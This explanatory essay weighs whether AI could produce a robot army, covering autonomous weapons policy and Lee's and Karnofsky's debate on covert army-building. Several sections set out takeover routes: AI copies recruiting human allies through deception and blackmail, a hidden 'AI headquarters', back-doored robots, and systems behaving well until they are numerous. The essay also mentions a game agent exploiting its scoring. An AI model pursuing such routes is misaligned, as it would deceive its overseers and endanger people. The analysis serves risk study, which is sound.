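# Could AI development produce a robot army? The argument from human involvement

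## What the claim says and what would count as a robot army

A robot army is a large force of machines that can apply and sustain organised violence with few or no human soldiers, whoever commands it. Films such as *The Terminator* popularised the idea, and some scientists, including the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark, have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could outmatch people and escape their control. Many others find a hostile army of machines hard to believe in, usually because of what building one would require rather than doubts about how clever computers might become. People would have to invent, manufacture, arm and maintain the physical machines, and it is hard to see why they would do that for a force that might turn on them.

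How far this argument reaches depends on what one means by an army, and on what one means by human involvement.

### What turns armed machines into an army

A robot army has to be armed, and it has to be large, because a handful of machines can kill people but cannot hold territory. Someone or something must set its objectives, coordinate its units and respond to what the enemy does. It also needs energy, ammunition and repairs for as long as the fighting lasts, since batteries and ammunition run out quickly in combat.

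South Korea's border robots met only part of this list. *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, by the AI researcher Mark Bishop, reprints a July 2010 *Stars and Stripes* report on machine-gun robots that South Korea had installed along the Demilitarized Zone, which separates it from North Korea. The robots had weapons, but they could not move, and people in a nearby command centre operated them. Officials would not say how many there were. The manufacturer's spokesman described them as members of a defence team alongside human soldiers, a description that fits military equipment better than an army.

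The definition does not specify who gives the orders. A state might run a robot army through its normal chain of command. A small group might instead use one for what researchers call an AI-enabled coup, in which a few people seize power by using AI systems in place of the people whose cooperation they would otherwise need. Or no human might command it, for instance because a misaligned AI (one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend) directs the machines. The same hardware could serve in all three cases. People who call a robot army far-fetched usually have in mind the force that no human commands, and the argument from human involvement applies most to that case. It applies less to a general who wants a robot army and has the budget for it, because the human involvement then comes from someone who wants the army to exist.

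### Autonomous weapons and the place of the human

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In principle, a robot army could consist entirely of remote-controlled machines instead. But if each machine needed its own operator, the army would need about as many people as an ordinary one, so a sizable robot army would have to rely heavily on autonomy.

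The definition follows that of the US Department of Defense. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes it from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, whose revised version took effect in January 2023. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), the revision changed the 2012 definition only by dropping the word "human" before "operator". The Congressional Research Service notes that other countries have not agreed on a common definition, and that the Pentagon classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, not by technological sophistication. A fairly crude device can therefore count as autonomous even though a very advanced one that waits for an order does not.

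Specialists often describe the operator's role as part of a decision loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. The South Korean robots worked this way, as *Stars and Stripes* described them. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Department of Defense rules from before 2023 allowed such weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles against attacks that come very fast or in overwhelming numbers, when a person could not approve each shot in time. The rules did not allow these weapons to select humans as targets.

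When a human is out of the loop, no person can intervene in time. The Internet Governance Project, a research group on technology policy, gives the example of drones that attacked soldiers in Libya's civil war in 2020. A UN report described weapons programmed to attack without a data link to their operator. This description establishes what the drones could do, but does not by itself prove that they picked their targets unaided in that battle.

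These labels are imprecise. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches them only roughly to the Pentagon's own categories, and warns that people use phrases such as "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" interchangeably, which makes it unclear what they mean in practice. The Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons also includes those that an operator supervises and can override. US policy has not required a person to approve every shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive, noted that the directive did not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, but did require a demanding review by senior officials, with exemptions for some systems.

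### The argument, premise by premise

In numbered steps, the argument from human involvement runs like this:

1. An army is a physical product. Someone has to invent it, build it and maintain it.
2. Each of these steps needs humans.
3. Humans would notice a force that someone or something was building against them, and would stop it.
4. Humans would not knowingly give up control of such a force.

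So a robot army is unlikely to arise by itself.

This argument is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. It doesn't depend on any limit to machine intelligence, so a cleverer AI would not refute it, because even a brilliant program without hands needs people to do physical work. On this argument, a hostile machine could also fail at many points, since a shortage of parts, a suspicious accountant or a strike at a power station could each end the project.

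Armies are physical products, but the claim that every step of making them needs humans is about technology, which changes. It would stop being true at the point the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls "self-sufficient AI", when AI systems have enough chips, power plants, factories and robots to maintain and copy themselves if all humans died. The claim that humans would notice, which the journalist Timothy B. Lee has also emphasised, covers a force that is hostile from the start to the people watching it. It does not cover an army that a government openly orders for its own defence and that later comes to serve somebody else, or nobody. The claim about giving up control depends heavily on the word "knowingly", because people can hand over control in small, sensible steps without ever considering the decision as a whole.

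### The conditional claim and the prediction

People draw two different conclusions from these premises, often without separating them. The first is the conditional claim that there will be no robot army without human delegation. Delegation here means a human decision to let a machine do or decide something that people used to do or decide. The second is the prediction that there will be no robot army.

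Accepting the conditional does not commit anyone to the prediction. Write D for the event that humans delegate enough of the building, upkeep and command for a robot army to exist, and A for the event that one appears. If A cannot happen without D, then

P(A) = P(D) × P(A | D)

where P(A | D) is the probability of a robot army given that delegation has taken place. It follows that P(A) can be no larger than P(D). Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of delegation on this scale is 2 per cent. Then the chance of a robot army is at most 2 per cent, and the sceptic has won. Suppose instead that it is 90 per cent. The conditional is still true, but it now excludes very little, and nearly everything depends on what happens after people have delegated. So the step from the conditional to the prediction needs a further claim, that delegation is unlikely, and this is a claim about the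 behaviour of governments, armed forces and companies. Facts about what machines can do on their own will not settle it.

The conditional is also trivially true if the original decision to develop AI counts as delegation, because every conceivable robot army, including one that kills everybody, would then have human delegation behind it. The Internet Governance Project comes close to this reading when it advises readers always to look for the humans behind the machine. That advice is good for assigning blame, but it gives no protection, because a person who made a decision ten years ago may have no way to reverse it today. The argument is reassuring only if people can stop the process while it is going on.

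### Five kinds of involvement

Humans can take part in a robot army by inventing, building or maintaining the machines, authorising their construction and use, or commanding them. Different people can fill these roles, and some, such as the inventors, may be dead before the first battle. A technician who replaces batteries may be indispensable to the force yet have no say over whom it shoots. She can exert pressure by refusing to work, but only until her employer can replace her with a machine. A minister who signs the purchase order has formal authority over the whole programme but may never learn how the machines choose their targets.

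Effective involvement is human participation that could change the outcome, as opposed to formal approval of what a machine has already decided. An officer who must confirm every target that a computer proposes is effectively involved if she has ten minutes, her own view of the scene and a superior who accepts refusals. If she has only ten seconds and the computer's summary, she still gives formal approval, but the outcome would be much the same without her. The same test applies outside the military, for example to a factory manager who signs off on designs that nobody on the staff can check.

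The argument from human involvement depends on people being able to stop a robot army from being built. Showing that people will be present at every stage is fairly easy, but they can stop it only if they can see what is happening, refuse to take part, and prevent others from overriding their refusal.

### What the sceptics have argued

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at the University of the West of England, has stated the sceptical view plainly. *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster* (Winfield, 2014) rejected the idea that ever-cleverer machines will reach a "singularity", the point at which they outstrip people for good, and overwhelm humanity. The Guardian's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* listing summarises his position as being that people need to be cautious but can maintain control. A few weeks later, *We should not be privileging the singularity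 hypothesis* (Winfield, 2014) compared the idea to faster-than-light travel. If people are asked to suppose that such travel will arrive within a century, and then hear all the nightmares that might follow from its misuse, they will soon want to stop the research and forget about climate change, because they have accepted vivid consequences in place of evidence for the premise.

In his opening statement at a British Academy debate, published on Robohub as *Does AI pose a threat to society?* (2017), Winfield called out-of-control superintelligence a fantasy but asked for rigorous safety engineering, technical standards and strongly enforced regulation. His model was civil aviation, which passengers trust because of strict rules and open investigation of accidents. This makes human control something that institutions have to achieve, which is more defensible than treating it as automatic. The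 comparison fits weapons less well than products whose buyers want them to be harmless, since armed forces buy weapons to be dangerous and seldom open them to outside inspectors.

The Internet Governance Project wrote its version of the argument in reply to Tegmark, who had asked what will happen once machines outsmart people at all tasks. It answered that humans, not AI, decide what tasks AI performs. On this view, only living things have values, so someone must tell a machine what to value and how much. To act against its program, a machine would have to stop depending on humans for energy, materials and code, and become physically autonomous and able to replicate itself. The project sees no progress towards that since 1950.

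Milton Mueller, the project's director, has also addressed the theme in academic work. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024) introduces a paper in which he counts anthropomorphism, or ascribing human traits to machines, among the fallacies behind fears of artificial general intelligence. He followed it with *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. Georgia Tech, his university, summarises the physical part of his case as being that an AI could not escape human control without robots to act for it and a power source and infrastructure to maintain itself, and that a data centre alone lacks this independence. Mueller also discusses a program that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game but circled the course instead, because that earned more points. He regards this as a scoring flaw that programmers can correct.

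The boat-racing program had no values of its own, but it still did something its makers had not intended. A badly specified goal could make an armed force dangerous in the same way, whether or not anyone would call the force alive. Mueller's case therefore depends mainly on whether people could correct such a force. They can correct a game on a researcher's computer, but it is much less clear that they could correct thousands of armed machines in the field, which their owners have made hard for an enemy to disable.

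The Internet Governance Project grants that autonomous weapons exist and that their autonomy is a problem. But it maintains that a drone which kills the wrong people is not at war with humanity, and that the humans who programmed and deployed it remain responsible. It compares such a drone to a high-speed train that gets out of control. This seems right about responsibility. However, the driver of a runaway train can no longer stop it, so the comparison implies that people can remain responsible for a machine after their involvement is no longer effective. Carafano (2020) reaches a similar conclusion in more popular terms in *AI Robopocalypse*, arguing that people are no more likely to face a menace from machines than from vampires, and that the real danger is that people will misuse AI.

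Bishop is sceptical of machine supremacy but still fears a robot army. He gives three reasons for thinking that computers will never match the whole of the human mind. First, he argues that if running the right program were enough for consciousness, a cup of tea would be conscious too, because one can map the same series of computational states onto any physical object. Second, he argues that computers lack understanding, citing John Searle's thought experiment of a man who produces correct Chinese replies by following written instructions but understands none of them. Third, he uses an argument from Roger Penrose that computers lack mathematical insight, though he acknowledges that critics have attacked it at length. A robot that cannot form its own goals would set out to subjugate mankind only if an engineer had programmed it to.

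Even if all three arguments succeed, a weapon can find a target and fire without the missing faculties. Bishop accepts this, and it worries him because he doubts that autonomous weapons can reliably tell combatants from civilians, judge a proportionate response or decide when force is necessary. He calls the result "artificial stupidity". In a shorter piece, *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, he writes that AI could threaten humanity's existence without becoming more intelligent than people.

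Bishop uses an example from bookselling. In April 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other and drove the price of an out-of-print book about flies up to $23,698,655.93. The sellers had delegated pricing to the programs, and nobody had chosen that price. Either seller could have corrected it by hand once they looked. Bishop fears the same kind of spiral between two "quasi-autonomous robot armies" on the Korean border, where a minor incursion could grow into a nuclear confrontation.

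## Whether an AI could build an army in secret

A misaligned AI that set out to build an army would have to hide the effort until people could no longer stop it. Timothy B. Lee argued in 2023 that it would fail. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had argued in 2022 that AI systems could defeat all of humanity if they tried. The two disagree mainly over how much an AI could do through people before anyone able to stop it noticed.

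### Permits, workers and ports

Lee argues that a rogue AI would start without the manpower, infrastructure and natural resources needed to rule the world. When a reader objected that he had not addressed Karnofsky's essay, Lee replied that he knew it but could not accept one step, in which the AI systems build enough military equipment to overpower civilisation.

To test that step, he supposed that the AI had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million virtual workers. It still could not simply hire people and build robot factories. Almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and the local authorities will want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for. The AI would also need many skilled people. They would work out what they were making, some of them would tell the government, and the government would probably shut the project down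 before the army was big enough to be dangerous.

Lee considered two ways an AI might avoid attention. It might build on a remote Pacific island, but a deserted island has no port or airport, so it could be years before the first factory was built. Skilled workers would be even harder to recruit there, and the US government would probably notice large deliveries to a place where nobody had lived. Or the AI might pay people to run small secret workshops around the world. Lee thinks these could produce many small arms, but not the heavy equipment that a global war also requires, which needs bigger plants. He concedes that a superintelligent AI might think of something he cannot.

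An applicant's intelligence doesn't change how long a planning office takes to approve an application. But Lee assumes the AI would have to start from scratch. An AI that worked through a company that already had factories and permits would skip several of his steps. Lee also assumes that the workers would understand what they were building.

### Karnofsky's route to an army

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Karnofsky considered only whether AI systems could win if they turned on people, leaving aside why they might do so. He assumed AI that can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do, rather than superintelligence.

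Developing such an AI system takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trains the first one could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year, more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces. Each copy might have the skills of a well-paid scientist, software engineer or financial trader. The copies could earn money, rent more computers, and research ways to run more copies on the computers they had.

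The AI copies would then need human allies. Karnofsky expects them to recruit these allies by manipulation, deception and blackmail, or by sincere promises of good treatment once AI systems are in charge. The allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names, so that the authorities would see only a human business. Alternatively, the copies might exploit security holes in a company's servers while appearing to work hard for the company.

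This leads to what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", meaning property where the AI systems can run servers and factories and no one can switch them off. It could be small. From there the systems could make drones and robots, break into other people's computers, or sell robots with hidden back doors. Once the headquarters had enough weapons and human allies, governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today. They might see that the AI systems were gathering resources and behaving badly without grasping how serious the threat was.

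The comparison with small countries leaves out the most dangerous period for the AI. Small countries mostly built up their armies and alliances openly, as states that other governments recognised. An AI with a secret headquarters would have to survive months or years with half-finished factories and nothing to deter an attack. Karnofsky does expect some warning signs, but he points out that in civil wars and revolutions people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. That is a good reason to fear a sudden revolt by machines that already exist. It is a weaker reason to fear that an AI could build new ones, because a factory takes just as long to build however suddenly the war begins.

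### How many copies could run

Karnofsky's count comes from a simple division. Let C be the computation used in training, r the computation per second that one copy needs, and T the number of seconds in a year. The number of copies that the same computation could run for a year is

N = C / (r × T)

He took C to be 10^30 basic arithmetic operations and r to be 10^14 operations per second, using figures from Ajeya Cotra's report on how much computation human-level AI might need. With T at about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, N is roughly 320 million.

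The result is very sensitive to r. Karnofsky's value is about a tenth of the report's central estimate, and using the central estimate without changing C would cut the count to 32 million. He notes that adopting all of the report's central assumptions would raise the count again, since they imply a later and much larger training run.

Running Karnofsky's 320 million copies would take more AI computing power than the whole world has now. One Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second at best, enough for ten copies, so a single developer would need 32 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s. That could run about 200 million copies if every chip worked perfectly and did nothing else. A company with a tenth of the world's stock, roughly the share that Epoch AI tentatively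 attributes to OpenAI at the end of 2025, could run about 20 million.

Other estimates fall below Karnofsky's as well:

- Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, arrived at tens of millions for OpenAI alone, but only on the narrow set of tasks that AI could then do.
- *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blog post that relies partly on what AI companies earn, put the figure for the whole world at 6.8 million.
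- AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expects a leading company to be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, on 6 per cent of its computing power. That amounts to 50 million at human speed, and it depends on large gains in efficiency that may not come.

So "several hundred million" looks too high for any one company today, though it could become realistic if computing power keeps growing. Lee's assumption of a million virtual workers is modest, since they would need about 100,000 H100s, or half a per cent of the world's stock. Customers could rent that many from ordinary data centres, and as Karnofsky says, the operation might look like a few people running a trading business.

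Hundreds of millions of copies would be harder to hide. If an H100 with its cooling and other equipment draws about one kilowatt, 32 million of them would use 32 gigawatts, roughly the output of 30 large nuclear reactors. Karnofsky suggests that a huge population of AI systems could run in a small space, perhaps underground, but with today's chips people would notice the power lines needed to supply them. More efficient chips would make the systems easier to hide.

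*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Karnofsky's scenario, in which hundreds of millions of AI copies working as researchers turn on their employer, leaves out geopolitics. By 2036, it argues, governments would have spent years competing fiercely over AI, as the United States and China already do over chips, so rivals and intelligence agencies would be watching a developer closely. The author holds this view only weakly and stresses how messy any such future would be.

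Lee's argument still applies even if Karnofsky's number is right. Virtual workers could write permit applications, but they could not pour concrete, even if there were a hundred times as many of them.

### Why ordinary robot factories would be visible

Some people who take AI takeover seriously agree with Lee about factories. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if an AI built a conventional robot industry, people would see it and attack it before it was complete. Until then the AI would depend on a few data centres, which people could bomb, sabotage or cut off from the grid. Losing electricity would stop the AI, while people can live without it for a while. A slow build-up would also give rival AI systems time to catch up.

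The post discusses possible ways around this. The best known is nanotechnology, meaning microscopic robots that copy themselves and arrange matter atom by atom. An AI that could design such robots might order the right DNA sequences from a laboratory and have working robots within weeks, too small for anyone to see. Nobody has built such robots. The post acknowledges that many people think both nanotechnology and superintelligence are unlikely, and that the combination is even less likely.

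Biotechnology is closer to what exists, since companies already make DNA to order. The suggestion is that an AI could program living organisms to do its work. However, no one knows how to make organisms that build and repair machinery, and the post itself points out that an AI could not move its own computations into them, so it would still need its data centres.

The third way needs no exotic science. If every household already owned a capable robot, an AI could take over those robots. Few people own such robots today, and the AI would have to seize control of machines from many manufacturers at once. But it would not need to hide any factories, because people would have built and bought the robots themselves. It would only have to hide that it controlled them.

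The post describes a "no-miracle" scenario for readers who reject both superintelligence and nanotechnology. An AI first gains power in one country, governing through human puppets. It then has robots build more robots there, largely underground, for perhaps a year before it attacks other countries. Chip factories are the main difficulty. A friendly government would remove the permit problem that Lee raises. But the post also says that the robot industry would have to grow to a size comparable to the whole world economy, and that hiding this could be difficult. That seems an understatement, because construction sites are visible from satellites, and trading partners would notice if a country began importing enormous quantities of machine tools.

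### What ten million drones a year would take

Ukraine's drone production gives some idea of how much an AI would have to hide. In July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine was producing 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*).

This figure comes from a wartime government and may describe factory capacity rather than actual output. In January the defence ministry planned for a little over 7 million drones in 2026, according to online.ua's *Ukraine plans to produce over 7 million drones in 2026*. Independent analysts cited in TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* expected 5 to 6 million. The table therefore shows the needs for both the official figure and half of it.

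The amounts per drone are assumptions, chosen to fit a small four-rotor machine. A worker is assumed to put in 1,800 hours a year.

| Item | Assumed per drone | 10 million drones a year | 5 million drones a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | 4 | 40 million | 20 million |
| Battery packs | 1 | 10 million | 5 million |
| Weight of batteries | 0.5 kg | 5,000 tonnes | 2,500 tonnes |
| Workers, final assembly only | 2 hours | about 11,000 | about 5,600 |
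| Workers, assembly and parts | 10 hours | about 56,000 | about 28,000 |

At the official rate, workshops have to produce about 27,000 drones and 110,000 motors a day. The table omits explosives, radios, spare batteries and transport. Even with a government behind it, the industry's further growth depends on funding, industrial capacity and access to components, among other things, according to TechRadar's *L'Ukraine veut produire jusqu'à 20 millions de drones*. A secret buyer would need the same components from the same suppliers, and they would want to know who was ordering tens of millions of motors.

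A much smaller project would be far easier to conceal. On the same assumptions, about 110 people could assemble 100,000 drones in a year, and a firm of that size attracts little attention. That many drones could do terrible damage in a surprise attack. But Ukraine, at its official rate, makes that number in less than four days, and it needs them because a war uses them up. A hidden workshop might equip a raid, but to supply an army it would have to keep replacing lost drones after the fighting had started, when everyone would be looking for it.

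Labour is the part of this calculation most likely to change. If robots did the assembly, far fewer workers could reveal the project, but it would still need motors, batteries and lorries.

### Whether people would help

Lee's argument is weakest where it relies on people being unwilling to help. An AI with money can pay them. It can also deceive them more easily than most criminals can, because it could run a company that looked entirely legitimate. Someone who solders circuit boards for what she believes is a maker of crop-spraying drones would have no reason to report her employer.

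If the workers do know, secrecy becomes fragile quite quickly. Suppose that each of n people has a probability p of reporting the project in a given year, that they decide independently, and that one report is enough to end it. The chance that the secret survives the year is then

(1 − p)^n

If 110 people are involved and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting the project, it has about a 90 per cent chance of staying secret. With 11,000 people, that chance drops to about 1 in 60,000. But if deception or loyalty cut each person's chance of reporting to one in ten thousand, even the larger group would have about a one-in-three chance of keeping the secret. Authorities also ignore some tips. Secrecy therefore depends heavily on how well an AI could win people over and keep them loyal.

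The UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford have tested the first half of that. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. For comparison, some participants chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

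The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers from an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still shifted opinion more than every group did. Their lead was 8.2 points over the members of the public, 5.9 over the canvassers and 4.6 over the debaters. When 43 of the debaters came back after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

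Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The most troubling result for anyone worried about deception is that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants were poor at telling which claims were accurate.

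In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had spent years raising funds for the charity. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision to donate after about four and a half months.

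This is good evidence that AI can out-argue skilled people in a short exchange of text, but we can infer very little from it about recruitment for a large illegal project. Giving pennies one has just received to a charity most people admire carries no risk. Someone who helps build a secret arsenal risks prison and has to keep helping for months, while family and colleagues may be urging her to stop. The participants had also volunteered and were paid for their time. The researchers point out that they tested only low-stakes text conversations between strangers.

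Some differences favour the AI, however. The participants had a single short conversation about each topic, whereas an AI could talk to a recruit every day. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations make the effect last. The AI could also offer a salary. It wouldn't have to persuade the average person, because it could approach millions of people and pick out the few who were already willing. But each approach would be another chance for somebody to alert the police.

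### When nobody needs to hide anything

A secret force large enough to defeat the world's armies therefore looks very hard to build with anything like present technology. But Karnofsky does not think secrecy is the most likely route. In Cold Takes, he expects by default that people will do most of the work themselves, because it is profitable. Companies would run huge numbers of AI systems, give them a part in high-level decisions and let them operate cars, robots and perhaps military drones. Systems with hostile aims could behave well in the meantime and let their numbers grow. On this account, they would need the headquarters at the end, once most of the machines were in place.

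Lee accepts the danger in that case. He called it "totally plausible" that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it then turned against them, and he was not sure they would have the foresight and discipline to avoid it. He objected to the idea that an AI could start with nothing and take over quickly. Permit offices and suspicious workers would not stop a force that a government had openly ordered. Lee's remedy is to keep AI away from weapons and other key infrastructure, which people would have to choose to do.

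## Whether humans stay involved in inventing new technology

Lee's remedy of keeping AI away from weapons is harder to apply to design than to manufacture, because a company can bar AI from its assembly line and still let it design what the line makes. The second premise of the argument from human involvement covers both design and manufacture, since someone has to invent a machine before anyone can build it. Until recently, only people did the inventing. AI now does part of that work, and whether the premise holds for invention depends on which part.

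### The steps from an idea to an approved design

Inventing a technology involves at least six kinds of work. The table illustrates them with a drone that can find its way when the enemy jams its satellite navigation.

| Step | In the drone project | Humans have left this step when |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Deciding that jamming is the problem to solve | Software decides which weapons to develop, and nobody reviews the list |
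| Producing ideas | Suggesting that the drone compare camera images with a stored map | People neither contribute ideas nor pick the ones to pursue |
| Designing | Working out the camera, code and airframe | Software turns a one-line brief into complete plans |
| Experimenting | Building prototypes and flying them | Machines build and test the prototypes with no technician present |
| Judging results | Deciding whether the drone works well enough | Software both sets the pass mark and marks the tests |
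| Approving use | Signing the order that puts the drone into service | New designs go into service automatically |

Real projects go back and forth between these steps, since a crashed prototype may send the team back for a new idea. But software can take over some steps years before others. This is easiest where checking an answer is quick and a mistake does little damage. Code runs or fails within seconds, so a program can write a thousand versions and keep the best, but a test flight takes a day and may destroy the prototype. Nobody can quickly check the choice of goal, because it may take a war to find out whether jamming was the right problem. Approval may stay with people because laws and military hierarchies require a person's signature, and they could keep requiring it long after software has taken over every earlier step.

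Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a similar progression among the company's staff. New employees carry out tasks that others specify, experienced ones design their own approach to a goal, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. Anthropic measures the progress of its Claude models against the same stages.

Sceptics mainly stress that people choose the goals. As the Internet Governance Project points out, even a weapon that picks its own victims attacks a type of target that people have defined. This is true of existing weapons. But the project also describes a kind of control that is spread across many people and organisations, as in a market, with no one person directing it. Arms development partly works like this. One army wants a faster drone because its rival has one, the rival responds, and manufacturers offer whatever sells. If software then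 used each side's latest losses to write the specification for its next model, every goal would still trace back to human purposes, but perhaps nobody would have chosen that goal.

### The case that people will stay

In a 2025 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for lasting human involvement. They restated it later that year in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects, but they think a long chain of causes links a new capability to its effects on society, and that people can intervene all along the chain. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* and published by the World Bank, divide the chain into four stages. For language models, these are the model itself, a product such as a code editor, early use by individuals who make simple apps, and a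 wider adaptation in which software becomes highly personal.

Each stage has its own speed limit. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect data for further improvements. The process took more than two decades because safety limited how far they could scale up each round. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

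They argue that an AI that improved its own code would not escape these limits, because many of them lie outside the system, such as the need to get permits or retrain hospital staff. Narayanan expects human work to shift towards specifying what AI should do and controlling it, which includes auditing systems before deployment, monitoring them and stepping in when something goes wrong. He and Kapoor think control needs no scientific breakthrough and can work without alignment, meaning without first making sure that an AI system's aims match people's.

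On this view, even if an AI designed an excellent combat robot in an afternoon, little would change until an army bought it, trained with it and wrote rules for its use. However, adoption in these examples is slow largely because people fear hurting someone. Weapons are meant to hurt people, and an army at war may tolerate failures that no hospital would accept.

*Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people moved to mental work when machines replaced muscle. If AI also takes over most thinking, including much of what a chief executive decides, it is unclear what people could still contribute.

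Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, written when GPT-3 was the leading language model, accepted that AI would surpass people in many technical fields. But they thought most writers had overlooked that an AI with its own long-term strategy would face people with AI tools, which could be just as good at engineering or hacking. The AI's remaining advantage would be in long-term planning, where Barak and Edelman expect extra intelligence to bring diminishing returns because the world is chaotic. Beyond some horizon, even a brilliant forecaster does no better than someone with a simple rule of thumb.

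As evidence, they cite Swedish men's scores in army entrance tests. Those who went on to run large companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. This suggests that companies don't pay their leaders for raw cognitive skill. But the scores cover only the range of human ability, so they can't show what a mind far outside that range would do with a company or in a war.

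Barak and Edelman distinguish work that people can judge on its own merits, such as the design of a bridge, from strategies that can be judged only by their results over years. They expect AI to be most useful for the first kind of work, and designing a weapon is mostly work of that kind. Their argument therefore supports a role for humans in choosing goals, but not in designing the technology.

### The reply from the AI Futures Project

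The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, answered Narayanan and Kapoor point by point in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, although the boldest ones set the pace. Hospitals may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but a study the group cites found that 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any institution arranging it. The adopters that matter in the group's scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. The group notes that in 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI developers.

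A doctor who asks a chatbot to check her treatment plan still decides on the treatment, so these figures show how quickly AI is spreading, not that people are no longer involved. They do suggest that an organisation's staff may start using AI well before its formal procedures reflect this. Engineers at an arms company could rely on AI for most of their ideas while the official design process looked unchanged.

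The group also doubts the supposed limits on the speed of progress. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so if AI has needed decades, it probably learns inefficiently from data, and that could change. This is a good reply to the view that the physical world limits how fast AI can learn. It is less convincing about regulation, because regulators have a century of experience with teenage drivers and would want evidence about a new kind of driver however quickly it had learned.

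The two sides disagree less about control than their titles suggest. The AI Futures Project thinks control is valuable in the early stages, when AI is about as capable as people, but expects it to fail against much more capable systems, just as ordinary computer security fails against a determined intelligence service. In 2025 the group expected AI to start improving itself in an accelerating loop within two to ten years, and it regards this as the main disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor don't, because they think the obstacles outside the AI system would remain even then, and they complain that the group's reply mostly doesn't address their argument. The AI Futures Project concedes that robots and factories face more barriers than software, though it expects AI to help overcome them.

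A 2026 LessWrong post, *AI is not normal technology*, grants that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. That seems right, and it matters for the second premise because people could stop doing one step of invention after another over twenty years and end up with no effective part in it.

### How much of AI research AI now does

Humans could drop out of AI research before other fields, because most of it happens on computers and the companies doing it know the tools best. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most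 of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

"Leads" therefore means less than it seems to, because somebody still gave the instruction and could reject the result. To reach AL5, Claude would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, which covers nearly every row of the table above. Anthropic also rated itself, using Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

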